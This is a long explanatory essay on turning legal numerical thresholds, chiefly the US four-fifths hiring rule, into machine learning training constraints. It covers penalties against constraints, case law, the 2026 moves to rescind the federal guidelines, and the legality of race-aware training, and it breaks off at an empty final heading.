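# Translating Legal Numerical Thresholds into Machine Learning Training Constraints

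## Legal thresholds and training constraints

A legal threshold is a number in a law, guideline, standard or settlement that changes how authorities treat conduct that crosses it. Speed limits are a familiar example. Other thresholds apply to the share of applicants an employer hires from each racial group, the amount of fraud a payment company lets through, or the computing power used to train an AI model. Most of these numbers are meant for people to apply. An inspector, judge or compliance officer measures what happened, compares it with the number and decides what the comparison means.

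A developer can also use a legal threshold as a training constraint, which is a condition imposed during training that the finished model has to satisfy. If the method works, the finished model meets the threshold on the developer's data. It can still fail to serve the purpose of the rule, and how easily this happens depends a good deal on what the threshold was for.

### What a number does in law

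The least demanding use of a legal threshold is as a screen, which helps an agency decide where to look. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the US ban on job discrimination, has used one called the four-fifths rule since 1978. Under the regulation as published by EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a hiring rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". In EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies described the rule as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies and said they did not intend it as a legal definition.

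A number can also serve as evidence that shifts the burden of proof. In a US lawsuit over a hiring test, the plaintiff usually starts with statistics. Courts often ask how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be by chance alone. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives the conventional cut-offs for this probability as 10%, 5% or 1%. If the probability is below the cut-off, the gap can establish a prima facie case, meaning a case strong enough to require an answer. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, as the EEOC explained in a letter. The employer can still lose if the plaintiff proves that another available practice would serve the same purpose with less impact.

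A safe harbour instead protects whoever meets its conditions. US mortgage lenders must check that borrowers can repay. If an ordinary first mortgage meets the federal definition of a "qualified mortgage" and its annual rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above a published benchmark, the law treats the lender as having met this duty, and the borrower cannot dispute it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer then has extra safety duties. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds only until someone proves otherwise. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose the risks those duties address.

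The last type of threshold is the binding limit, where crossing the threshold itself triggers a consequence. EU payment rules let a payment company skip the usual two-step identity check on an online card payment of up to €100 if its fraud rate on such payments is no higher than 0.13%. A company above that rate loses the exemption.

Keeping a model under a binding limit or inside a safe harbour has legal value in itself, but meeting a screening threshold has much less. Raghavan and Kim point out that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find discrimination, so an employer whose model has a ratio of 0.81 may have done no more than avoid an agency's attention.

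### Selection rates, impact and treatment

An example from the agencies' 1979 guidance illustrates most of the hiring rule's terms. Eighty white people and 40 Black people apply for a job, and the employer hires 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision, here 60% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate. Here it is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.50, which is far below the rule's threshold of 0.80.

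Suppose the gap came from a written test that everyone took, with the same pass mark for all and no mention of race. The legal question is then disparate impact, which means unjustified disadvantage to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. If the test does identify people who can do the job, it may be lawful despite the 0.50 ratio. Now suppose the employer, worried by that ratio, lowers the pass mark for Black applicants only. The ratio improves, but the employer is treating people differently because of race, which is disparate treatment. The two concepts are in tension whenever someone tries to repair a ratio.

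Computer scientists have blurred the distinction between the adverse impact ratio, which is a measurement, and disparate impact, which is a legal finding that may or may not follow from it. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how fairness research took the four-fifths ratio out of its employment setting and called the ratio itself "disparate impact". This reduced a legal conclusion that depends on the choice of comparison population, the statistical test, the employer's defence and the available alternatives to a single division. The comparison group also changed. The agencies compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while the borrowed definition compares a minority with the majority, which may not have the highest rate. It is safer to keep the two terms separate.

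The legal status of the four-fifths rule is unsettled. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the guidelines that contain the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights statute. According to National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying them. Disparate impact liability would remain even without the guidelines, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026).

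### Objective, constraint and penalty

A model that an employer might use is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer needs data, such as records of past employees and whether each was still in the job after two years, and an objective, which is a single score for how wrong the model's predictions are. Software then searches for good parameters by adjusting them in small steps, each meant to lower the score, until further steps barely help. Raghavan and Kim describe this procedure as an instruction to find the model that makes the most accurate predictions on the data. The instruction does not include selection rates, so the resulting model may have any adverse impact ratio.

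A constraint changes what counts as an answer. In the notation of Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, the problem becomes:

minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε

Here x stands for the parameters, f for the prediction error, g for the quantity that the rule limits, and ε for the limit. A model that satisfies the condition is feasible, and the feasible set contains all such models. Training selects the feasible model with the lowest error and excludes any model outside the set, even one that is very accurate and only just fails the condition.

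Many developers use a penalty instead of a constraint. They add the limited quantity g(x) to the objective with a fixed weight c and minimize f(x) + c·g(x). The limit ε no longer appears in the problem. The weight c determines how much error the developer will accept in return for a given reduction in g, and the level of g results from this trade-off instead of being set directly.

Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which no penalty coefficient works. The task is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted point is where sin x equals ε. Suppose the limit is replaced with a penalty, c sin x, added to the objective. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit is broken. For any c above 1, the minimum jumps to x = 0, where sin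 x is 0 but cos x is at its largest. The correct answer lies between these two points, and no value of c produces it. The penalty fails because of the curvature of the trade-off between cos x and sin x. In convex problems a suitable coefficient does exist, though it still has to be found, but neural networks rarely give rise to convex problems.

Even when a suitable penalty coefficient exists, finding it takes work. In one experiment, the same researchers trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used a method that adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the model violates the limit and lowering it when the model exceeds the requirement. This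 method brought the average to 70% at 15 of 20 settings. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer sweep might well have found a coefficient that worked, so the experiment is evidence that tuning a penalty is laborious, not that it is impossible.

Their other argument, which will interest a regulator more, is that constraints make it easier to notice when a requirement has been relaxed. Anyone can check whether a model meets a threshold of "at least 70%", and lowering that threshold to 65% is a visible change. Lowering a coefficient from 2 to 1.5 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

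A third way to use a legal threshold is to test the finished model against it, without building it into training. Raghavan and Kim describe how firms typically do this in hiring. The firm builds a model, measures the selection rates, removes the data fields that contribute to any significant gap, and rebuilds, repeating the process until the model passes. A single test only measures the model if nobody then changes it, but testing and rebuilding until the model passes makes the test a constraint too. The firm enforces this constraint by hand and keeps no record of the accuracy lost along the way.

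None of the three guarantees anything about new applicants. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and still violate it in use. Developers therefore also check the constraint on held-out data, which are records kept out of training.

### From hindsight to search

Agencies applied the four-fifths ratio after the hiring had happened, so an official could consider the context as well as the number. In an example from the 1979 guidance, an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67, but the agencies said they would not find adverse impact on that basis alone, because four hires are too few to mean much. Raghavan and Kim call this use retrospective. A training constraint uses the ratio prospectively, to guide the search for a model before anyone has applied, and the software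 can use only the context that the developer has written into the problem.

Industrial psychologists have long checked draft hiring tests against the ratio. According to Raghavan and Kim, they consider the result alongside the test's validity and other needs of the job, then judge whether to adjust the test or drop it. Automatic enforcement fixes the trade-off in advance and returns one model, so the developer may have little idea what the rejected alternatives looked like.

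The search also settles on the lowest achievable ratio that meets the threshold. In the example of 120 applicants, now with 60 jobs, ranking purely on predicted performance selects 48 white and 12 Black applicants. Meeting a required ratio of at least 0.80 means replacing some white applicants with Black applicants. Each swap slightly lowers predicted performance, so the search makes as few as possible. Five swaps produce a ratio of 0.79, which fails. Six produce 42 white and 18 Black hires, selection rates of 52.5% and 45%, and a ratio of 0.86. The search stops there, although a seventh swap would bring the rates closer together. With ten times as many applicants and jobs, each swap changes the ratio less, and the search stops at 428 white and 172 Black hires, a ratio of 0.804.

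The same thing happens in any problem of this form. If a model is within the limit and a slightly different model closer to the limit would predict better, the search moves to the second model. It continues until it reaches the limit or no neighbouring model predicts better. The solution therefore tends to be at the limit, as it was at 70% in the experiment and at sin x = ε in the worked example.

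The most accurate model may already satisfy the limit, in which case the constraint has no effect. Raghavan and Kim also cite research showing that many models of nearly equal accuracy can exist for one task, with quite different gaps between groups. In those cases, a fairer model sacrifices almost no accuracy, but a constraint that only requires reaching 0.80 does not direct the search toward it.

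Developers also meet such numbers outside hiring. Vendors of credit models sometimes cite the four-fifths ratio as a measure of compliance, although it comes from employment guidelines. China's standard for public chatbots sets minimum and maximum refusal rates on test questions. In a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta accepted a numerical limit on how much the audience for a housing advertisement may differ from the people eligible to see it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, sets a threshold in computing power. The largest developers also publish safety frameworks that identify levels of dangerous ability.

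| Threshold | Source | Legal job | What a developer would constrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio of 0.80 in hiring | US employee selection guidelines, 1978 | Screen | Ratio of selection rates |
| The same 0.80 in credit | Borrowed from hiring | None of its own; an informal benchmark | Ratio of approval rates |
| At least 95% refusals on questions a chatbot should refuse, at most 5% on those it should answer | Chinese standard for generative AI services | Limit that providers must meet to register a service | Refusal rates on the two sets of questions |
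| Fraud rate of 0.13% on online card payments up to €100 | EU payment rules | Binding limit on an exemption | Fraud among the payments a model waves through |
| Gap of at most 10% between eligible and actual audience, for set shares of housing advertisements | Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department | Binding limit | Difference between the two audiences by sex and estimated race |
| 10²⁵ operations in training | EU AI Act, 2024 | Rebuttable presumption | Total training compute |
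| 10²⁶ operations in training | California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Line that decides which models the law covers | Total training compute |
| Levels of dangerous ability, mostly in words | Developers' safety frameworks | Trigger for stronger safeguards | Measured performance on dangerous tasks |

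## Reading the four-fifths rule before coding it

A programmer can compute an adverse impact ratio in one line of code, but the guideline that sets the 0.80 threshold, section 1607.4(D) of Title 29 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, is five sentences long. Only the first contains the threshold. In the other four, the agencies explain when a ratio above 0.80 may still indicate adverse impact, when a ratio below it may not, and what to do when there is too little data or none.

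The 80% figure predates the federal guideline. According to Dan Biddle, a consultant who has written about its history, it came from a committee on testing that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission set up in 1971. Some members wanted 70% and others 90%, and they settled on 80%. California first used the figure as an exemption. A gap counted only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the state disregarded even a significant gap if the protected group's acceptance rate was at least 80% of everyone else's. In 1978 the federal agencies made the ratio the main test, ahead of statistical significance. They explained the following year that a ratio is easy to calculate, and that an employer that hires few people can have a large and real gap that no significance test will confirm.

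### The five sentences

The rule's first sentence, as published by the EEOC, sets the line at four-fifths and describes how agencies will "generally" treat ratios below and above it, so officials can depart from the number in either direction. The sentence does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.80. This gap hardly matters to an investigator, but training tends to stop at the boundary, so a developer has to decide whether 0.80 passes.

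The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 65% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.84, which would pass. But the guideline requires comparison with the Asian rate, and on that basis both the Black rate, at 0.65, and the white rate, at 0.77, fail.

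Under the second sentence, a ratio above 0.80 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged members of a group from applying. The discouragement condition closes a loophole, because an employer could raise a group's selection rate by putting off its weaker applicants, for example by advertising a requirement it does not enforce. The people who stayed away would never appear in the data.

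Under the third sentence, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants unusual. Suppose a company runs recruitment events in Black neighbourhoods and doubles its Black applicants, many of whom lack a licence that the job requires. It hires a few more Black workers than before, but the Black selection rate falls, and so does the ratio. An official can take the recruiting into account, but if a developer has coded only the ratio, the software will treat the drop as a deterioration and adjust the model to compensate.

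The last two sentences are about evidence. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, officials may look at a longer period, or at results from other employers that used the same procedure in a similar way. If an employer has not kept the figures, and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

### What a low ratio set in motion

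Employers cared about 0.80 because falling below it meant validation work. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counted as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it by showing in a formal study that it was related to the job. There are three accepted kinds of study. A criterion study shows that people who score well on the test also do well at work, usually with a correlation significant at the 5% level. A content study shows that the test is a sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait the job depends on.

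None of these studies is quick. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) counts 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines class as "essential" for a criterion study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study. The counts are part of an argument that the burden is unlawful, but they give a fair idea of the work.

The Guidelines did not require an employer to validate a procedure that had no adverse impact, and they let an employer with a low ratio switch to another procedure instead of validating the first. Getting above 0.80 was therefore often cheaper than validation. The Supreme Court created disparate impact liability in 1971 to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" to employment, yet an employer with a ratio of 0.81 could keep using a test that did not predict job performance, and no agency was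 likely to ask for evidence. An employer could likewise use a model trained to reach 0.80 even if it did not predict job performance.

### The same ratio with 10, 100 and 1,000 applicants

If two groups of equal size have selection rates of 30% and 20%, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67, however large the groups are. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the employer had filled the same number of jobs at random.

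| Applicants in each group | Hires | Ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 2 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 100 | 30 and 20 | 0.67 | about 14% |
| 1,000 | 300 and 200 | 0.67 | less than one in a million |

In the first row, five jobs cannot divide evenly between two groups, so the closest possible split is three and two. An employer filling five jobs from these applicants therefore cannot satisfy the four-fifths rule, and a developer who imposed the ratio on a batch this small would have an empty feasible set. In 1979, the agencies considered it generally inappropriate to require validation where choosing one different person would leave the other group behind, as it would here.

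With 1,000 in each group, nobody would attribute the gap to chance. The middle row is harder to interpret because its ratio is far below 0.80, but a court using any of the conventional cut-offs, from 10% down to 1%, would not call the difference statistically significant. The official must judge whether 100 applicants is a "small number".

### Why selective employers fail more easily

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of another has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the difference is 20 hires against 15, and random selection would produce a gap that large about half the time. An employer that hires 90% of one group and 73% of the other has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although with 1,000 applicants in each group the gap is 170 hires. Even with only 100 applicants in each group, random selection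 would produce a difference in hiring rates that large less than 1% of the time.

If the highest selection rate is h, the four-fifths rule tolerates a gap of up to 0.2h, which is 0.4 percentage points when h is 2% and 18 points when h is 90%. The second case looks even worse when we count rejections, since the employer can turn away 10% of one group and 28% of the other.

An employer can exploit this without changing its test. Suppose scores in two groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the pass mark admits the top 10% of the higher-scoring group, it admits 3.7% of the other, a ratio of 0.37. If the employer lowers the mark until 90% of the first group passes, 78% of the second group passes, and the ratio rises to 0.87. A vendor that reports the ratio without the selection rate therefore gives very little information about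 the test.

### The ratio in court

Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, requires a plaintiff to show that a particular practice "causes a disparate impact", but it does not specify a ratio or any other measure of how large the impact must be.

The Supreme Court came closest to addressing the question in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), in which a Black bank employee sued after being repeatedly passed over for promotion. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, declined to adopt any rigid mathematical formula. She wrote that the four-fifths rule had provided no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". Courts would decide case by case whether a disparity was substantial enough to suggest that the employment practice had caused it.

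Lower courts have let plaintiffs proceed without showing a violation of the four-fifths rule. In *Stagi v. Amtrak* (2010), women challenged a rule requiring unionised staff to spend a year in their current post before seeking promotion to management. A federal appeals court revived their claim and remarked that the four-fifths rule had "not been particularly persuasive" as a precondition for such a case.

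In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers had lost their jobs after a hair test for cocaine. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive, against just under 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of the pass rates, 98.7% to 99.7%, is 0.99, but the Black failure rate is more than four times the white rate. The city argued that so small a difference in pass rates had no practical importance, but the appeals court held that a statistically significant gap was enough for the officers' initial showing. Other federal courts have given more weight to the practical size of the gap, so a developer cannot rely on either view everywhere.

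A low ratio does not settle a case either. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Black and Hispanic firefighters in New Haven passed promotion exams at about half the rate of white candidates, well below the four-fifths threshold. The Supreme Court accepted that this made a prima facie case, but said it was far from a strong basis for thinking the city would have been liable, because the city could still have defended the exams as job-related. After the plaintiffs in *Jones* won on the statistics, the appeals court accepted in 2016 that the hair test was job-related, leaving in dispute whether the department had refused a less harmful alternative.

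### How the guideline became a software metric

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues gave computer science its standard version of the rule in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2015), a paper that also proposed a way to repair biased data. By their definition, a set of decisions has disparate impact if

P(C = YES | X = 0) / P(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

where C is the decision, X = 1 marks the majority group and X = 0 the minority. The left-hand side is the minority's selection rate divided by the majority's.

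This definition is convenient for research because anyone with the data gets the same answer, and researchers can prove theorems from it. But it reproduces only the first sentence of the guideline, drops the word "generally", and changes the comparison group. A ratio of exactly 0.80 now fails. The definition also leaves out the number of applicants, so all three rows of the table above get the same verdict.

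Software toolkits then spread the definition to people who had not read the paper. IBM's AI Fairness 360, an open-source library released in 2018, has a function called "disparate impact" that returns this ratio, and IBM's demonstration of the library treats values from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. Aequitas, an auditing tool from the University of Chicago, by default also applies an 80% tolerance to ratios of error rates, which the guideline does not mention. Fairlearn, a library that began at Microsoft, uses the more neutral name "demographic parity ratio" and divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, which is closer to the agencies' method.

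Watkins and colleagues describe the borrowing of the rule as "epistemic trespassing", in which experts in one field pass judgment in another without training in it. They object that it confuses a measurement with a legal finding, and that the borrowed rule has acquired a moral force the original lacked. The original described when the agencies would take an interest in an employer. A developer who reads "fair: 0.8 to 1.25" on a screen may conclude that a 20% shortfall is acceptable. The agencies rejected that reading in 1979, when they answered "no" to the question of whether the rule meant they would tolerate up to 20% discrimination.

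The criticism is fairer to the label than to the formula. Researchers need something to measure, and the ratio of selection rates is a sensible quantity to report. But naming a function "disparate impact" makes it easy for users to mistake its output for a legal conclusion. Renaming it would help, and Fairlearn's user guide now warns that people often misapply the four-fifths rule. Even with a new name, a developer who wants to include the parts of the rule that the formula omits would have to code them or leave them to a person.

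### What 0.80 refers to if the guideline goes

The federal government is now withdrawing the source of the four-fifths figure. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which explained how the existing rules on adverse impact applied to AI hiring tools, disappeared from the agency's website in early 2025. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that an employer only needs to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), that opinion does not have the force of law, but other agencies have acted on it. OPM, the government's personnel office, cited it when removing the Guidelines from federal hiring rules, a change that took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

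On 16 October 2026 the White House received two rules for review, one from the EEOC and one from the Justice Department, that would each rescind the Guidelines. The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026), which runs to 21 October, lists both as pending. It is unclear whether the EEOC kept to its planned November date or whether the Justice Department has since published its rule.

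A separate EEOC proposal, which may affect developers more, would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) explains that employers have relied on that duty and the annual workforce reports, which the EEOC also wants to abolish, as their legal basis for collecting such data from applicants. Without the data, nobody can calculate a ratio or train a model to meet one. Some state reporting requirements would remain.

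Disparate impact liability would survive because the statute contains both the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defence, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes. States also have their own disparate impact rules. But employers would lose the agencies' standard method of proving the defence. Judges may still find that method persuasive, since it reflects decades of testing research and Supreme Court precedent, but nobody knows yet.

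If the rescissions take effect, a developer's 0.80 threshold will reflect a former enforcement policy and a rule of thumb that courts have never treated as binding. The EEOC will no longer generally assure employers who pass that it sees no adverse impact, or require those who fail to validate their models, although a plaintiff who shows a significant gap can still force an employer to justify its model. Evidence that the model predicts job performance would then help an employer more than a ratio of 0.81. A developer who keeps the number should record it as the company's own choice, adapted from the 1978 guideline, and not as "EEOC compliant", because the EEOC would no longer have a four-fifths rule to comply with.

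### Questions to ask of any legal number

Before coding a legal threshold, a developer should find out what happens when it is crossed. A selection-rate ratio below 0.80 brought scrutiny and paperwork, which an employer with a well-validated test might reasonably accept to keep the test, but a binding limit doesn't allow that choice. This difference affects how much accuracy is worth giving up to satisfy the constraint.

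The denominator needs as much care as the threshold. The EU's card-fraud limit is a share of the money spent, not of the number of payments. In hiring, the denominator is the number of applicants for a particular job, and pooling several jobs can hide a low ratio in each of them. Suppose an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants for one job, and 10% and 7% for another. Both jobs have a ratio of 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. If 1,000 men apply in equal numbers to both jobs, while 800 women apply to the first and 200 to the second, the employer hires 300 men and 294 women, and the pooled ratio is 0.98.

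The stage at which the ratio is measured also matters. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a written exam at 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final result did not excuse the exam's disparate impact. A developer whose model only draws up a shortlist therefore cannot count on later interviews to make up for a low ratio in the shortlist.

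The choice of comparison group can reverse a result, as the three-group example showed, and the law may also limit which groups count. The Guidelines call for a check on each group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the employer's workforce, but the agencies did not require separate comparisons for combinations such as Black women. A model can therefore pass the checks for women and for Black applicants while selecting very few Black women.

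The Guidelines set the period for calculating the ratio at a year or less. Software can enforce a ratio on every batch of applicants, but the ratio in a small batch varies widely by chance, so constraining each one would fit the model to noise. A yearly total is steadier, although a high ratio in one part of the year can hide a low ratio in another.

A developer can code some of the rule's exceptions, for example by applying the ratio only above a minimum number of applicants or by adding a significance test. Other exceptions depend on facts that are not in the training data, such as a recruitment drive or a job advertisement that discouraged people from applying, and someone at the company has to look for those before trusting the ratio.

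## Whether training to the number is lawful

A developer cannot enforce an adverse impact ratio without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The search described earlier, which replaced six white applicants with six Black ones, required knowing every applicant's race to decide whom to swap. A developer who trains to the ratio to avoid disparate impact may therefore commit disparate treatment. Whether that happens depends largely on when the developer uses the group data and for what purpose.

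### The ban on adjusting scores

The most specific prohibition is section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991 and which appears in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. It forbids an employer to adjust scores, use different cutoff scores or "otherwise alter the results of" employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end "race norming", in which public employment offices converted an aptitude-test score into a percentile within the applicant's own racial group, so a Black applicant and a white applicant could receive different scores for the same answers.

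Section 703(l) has no exception for good motives or business need. The simplest way to make the six swaps is to use a lower cutoff for Black applicants, and an employer that did this would almost certainly break the law.

It is less clear whether the section covers training. A court could easily treat a model's score as a test score. But arguably the employer alters nobody's score, because the constraint shapes the scoring formula before any applicant is scored, and the same formula then applies to everyone. An opponent would reply that developers usually also train an unconstrained model for comparison, and that the constraint alters the scores that model gives.

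Other parts of the U.S. Code make it harder to rely on timing alone. An employer breaks the law if race was "a motivating factor" in any employment practice, even alongside other motives. The Code protects ability tests, but only if the employer has not "designed, intended or used" them to discriminate. Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, so an employer could not defend a constrained model against that charge by showing that it is accurate.

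### *Ricci* and the design stage

New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' exam over a racial gap in the scores. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) held that the city had acted because of race, even though it was trying to comply with disparate impact law. An employer may take race-based action for that purpose only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A good-faith fear of liability is not enough. The Court reasoned that employers would otherwise discard lawful tests at the slightest hint of a disparity, which would amount to "a de facto quota system".

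The gap alone did not give New Haven that basis, so a developer whose unconstrained model has a ratio of 0.60 cannot justify a race-based correction with the ratio alone. The developer would also need strong evidence that the model is not job-related, or that the employer is refusing an equally good alternative with less impact. If the model does not predict job performance, the employer should stop using it rather than constrain it.

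The U.S. Supreme Court also allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The justices objected to New Haven changing course after candidates had spent time and money preparing for exams with announced criteria. Defenders of race-aware training say it belongs to the design stage because it normally takes place before applicants apply. This reading is reasonable, but a fair opportunity for each individual is not obviously the same as a required ratio between groups. A vendor that retrains its model halfway through a hiring round, after seeing who passed, would be in much the same position as New Haven.

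### Individuals, quotas and proxies

In *Connecticut v. Teal*, the Supreme Court held that a good final promotion rate did not excuse a biased exam, because Title VII protects individuals and not just groups. Even a satisfactory ratio at every stage is therefore not a sufficient response to a qualified person whom the model wrongly rejected.

Both sides of the debate about training can find support in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based on statistics alone could push defendants into adopting numerical quotas. A ratio constraint is looser than a fixed quota, since the number of hires from each group depends on who applies, but it is still a numerical target. The Court also accepted that a housing authority may be aware of race when it sets its goals, if it pursues them by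 race-neutral means.

*SFFA v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-based university admissions. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) recounts the Court's findings that such programmes lacked measurable objectives, unavoidably used race in a negative way and had no meaningful end point. The case did not involve Title VII, but hiring raises the same concern about negative use, because places are limited and an advantage for one applicant is a disadvantage for another. The ratio gives a constraint a measurable objective, but a constraint that the developer reapplies at every retraining has no end point.

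The Court added that universities may not do indirectly what they may not do directly. This affects proxies, variables that stand in for race, such as a postcode. Fagan explains that universities may still use neutral criteria that correlate with race, such as family income, but may not choose them to exclude a racial group. The same variable can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on why the developer included it.

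### Four uses of group data

A developer can use group data in four main ways, which the table lists from the greatest legal exposure to the least.

| Use of group data | Effect on applicants | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs for each group | Two people with the same score can get different decisions | Section 703(l) forbids it in terms |
| Group membership as an input to the model | Changing only the applicant's race can change the score | Direct evidence of disparate treatment, and possibly a breach of 703(l) |
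| Group data in training only | Identical applications get identical scores, from a formula shaped by the ratio | A court may find that the developer's purpose was racial |
| Group data only to choose among finished models | Identical applications get identical scores, from a formula built without group data | The choice itself may count as race-based |

The last option is the easiest to defend because Title VII already lets a plaintiff win by pointing to a less harmful alternative. It would be odd if an employer could not look for that alternative itself. Some lenders go further and keep demographic data away from the people who build their models.

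Still, the last two options can produce nearly the same result. For example, a developer could train 10,000 models without group data, then pick the most accurate one with a ratio above 0.80. A court may care more about whether the employer gave up accuracy than about which technique it used. An employer choosing between two equally accurate models needs some other criterion, and a smaller disparity is a reasonable one, but giving up accuracy to reach 0.80 shows that the ratio was the purpose.

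### When the model cannot see the group

Using group data in training but withholding it from the finished model looks like a good compromise, because the model then treats identical applications identically. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) tested how such models reach their ratios.

Lipton and colleagues simulated records of 2,000 job applicants. Past employers had hired purely on experience, which averaged about five years for women and about 11 for men. The records also included hair length, which had no bearing on the job but tended to be greater for women. The researchers then trained a model to equalise hiring rates between the sexes, though it did not take sex as an input. The model hired women at about 1.05 times the rate of men, but it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women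 with more than 12 years' experience who would have been hired under the old practice, and accepted some long-haired men who would not have been.

The researchers found the same pattern in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other data predicted gender only slightly better than chance, but imposing the constraint still changed 43 applicants from accepted to rejected, including five women whose records resembled the men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the constrained model favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields such as machine learning, so a woman who wanted to study machine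 learning could lose her place because of a constraint meant to help women.

Separate cutoffs avoid this problem. Suppose an employer must hire one of two women, whose chances of doing well are 70% and 60%. Hiring the stronger candidate and rejecting the other gives an expected 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 correct decisions out of two. The reverse gives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Whatever share of each group the employer must hire, the most accurate choice is always the top of that group. Lipton and colleagues prove the general result. If p(x, z) is the probability of success for a person with characteristics x in group z, the most accurate rule that meets the ratio is to accept whenever

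p(x, z) ≥ t_z

where t_z is a cutoff for that group. A model that cannot see z can match this rule's accuracy at the same selection rates only if it makes the same decisions.

In the admissions data, the unconstrained model had a ratio of 0.714. The constrained model never got above 0.776, so it would have failed the four-fifths rule. With separate cutoffs, Lipton and colleagues reached 0.783 at the same accuracy, and almost 1.00 with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. On five public datasets, the constraint raised the ratio in three and lowered it in two. These figures come from one training method, which only approximates the constraint, and a better method might do better. The proof does not depend on the method, but it assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities, which nobody does.

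If the other data (x) completely reveal group membership (z), the two approaches are equivalent, because the model can compute z from x and apply any rule that uses z directly. Lipton and colleagues conclude that such a model should be just as legally suspect as one that is given the group. They also warn that the constraint rewards developers for adding data that predict race or sex but not job performance.

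Given these findings, the developer's most accurate way to meet the ratio, which also keeps the best-qualified people in each group ahead of the others in that group, is the one that section 703(l) most clearly forbids. The approach that looks more lawful can reject a well-qualified woman because her record looks like a man's, and after *Teal* the employer could not defend the rejection by pointing to the number of other women it hired.

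### Whether aiming at a ratio is treatment

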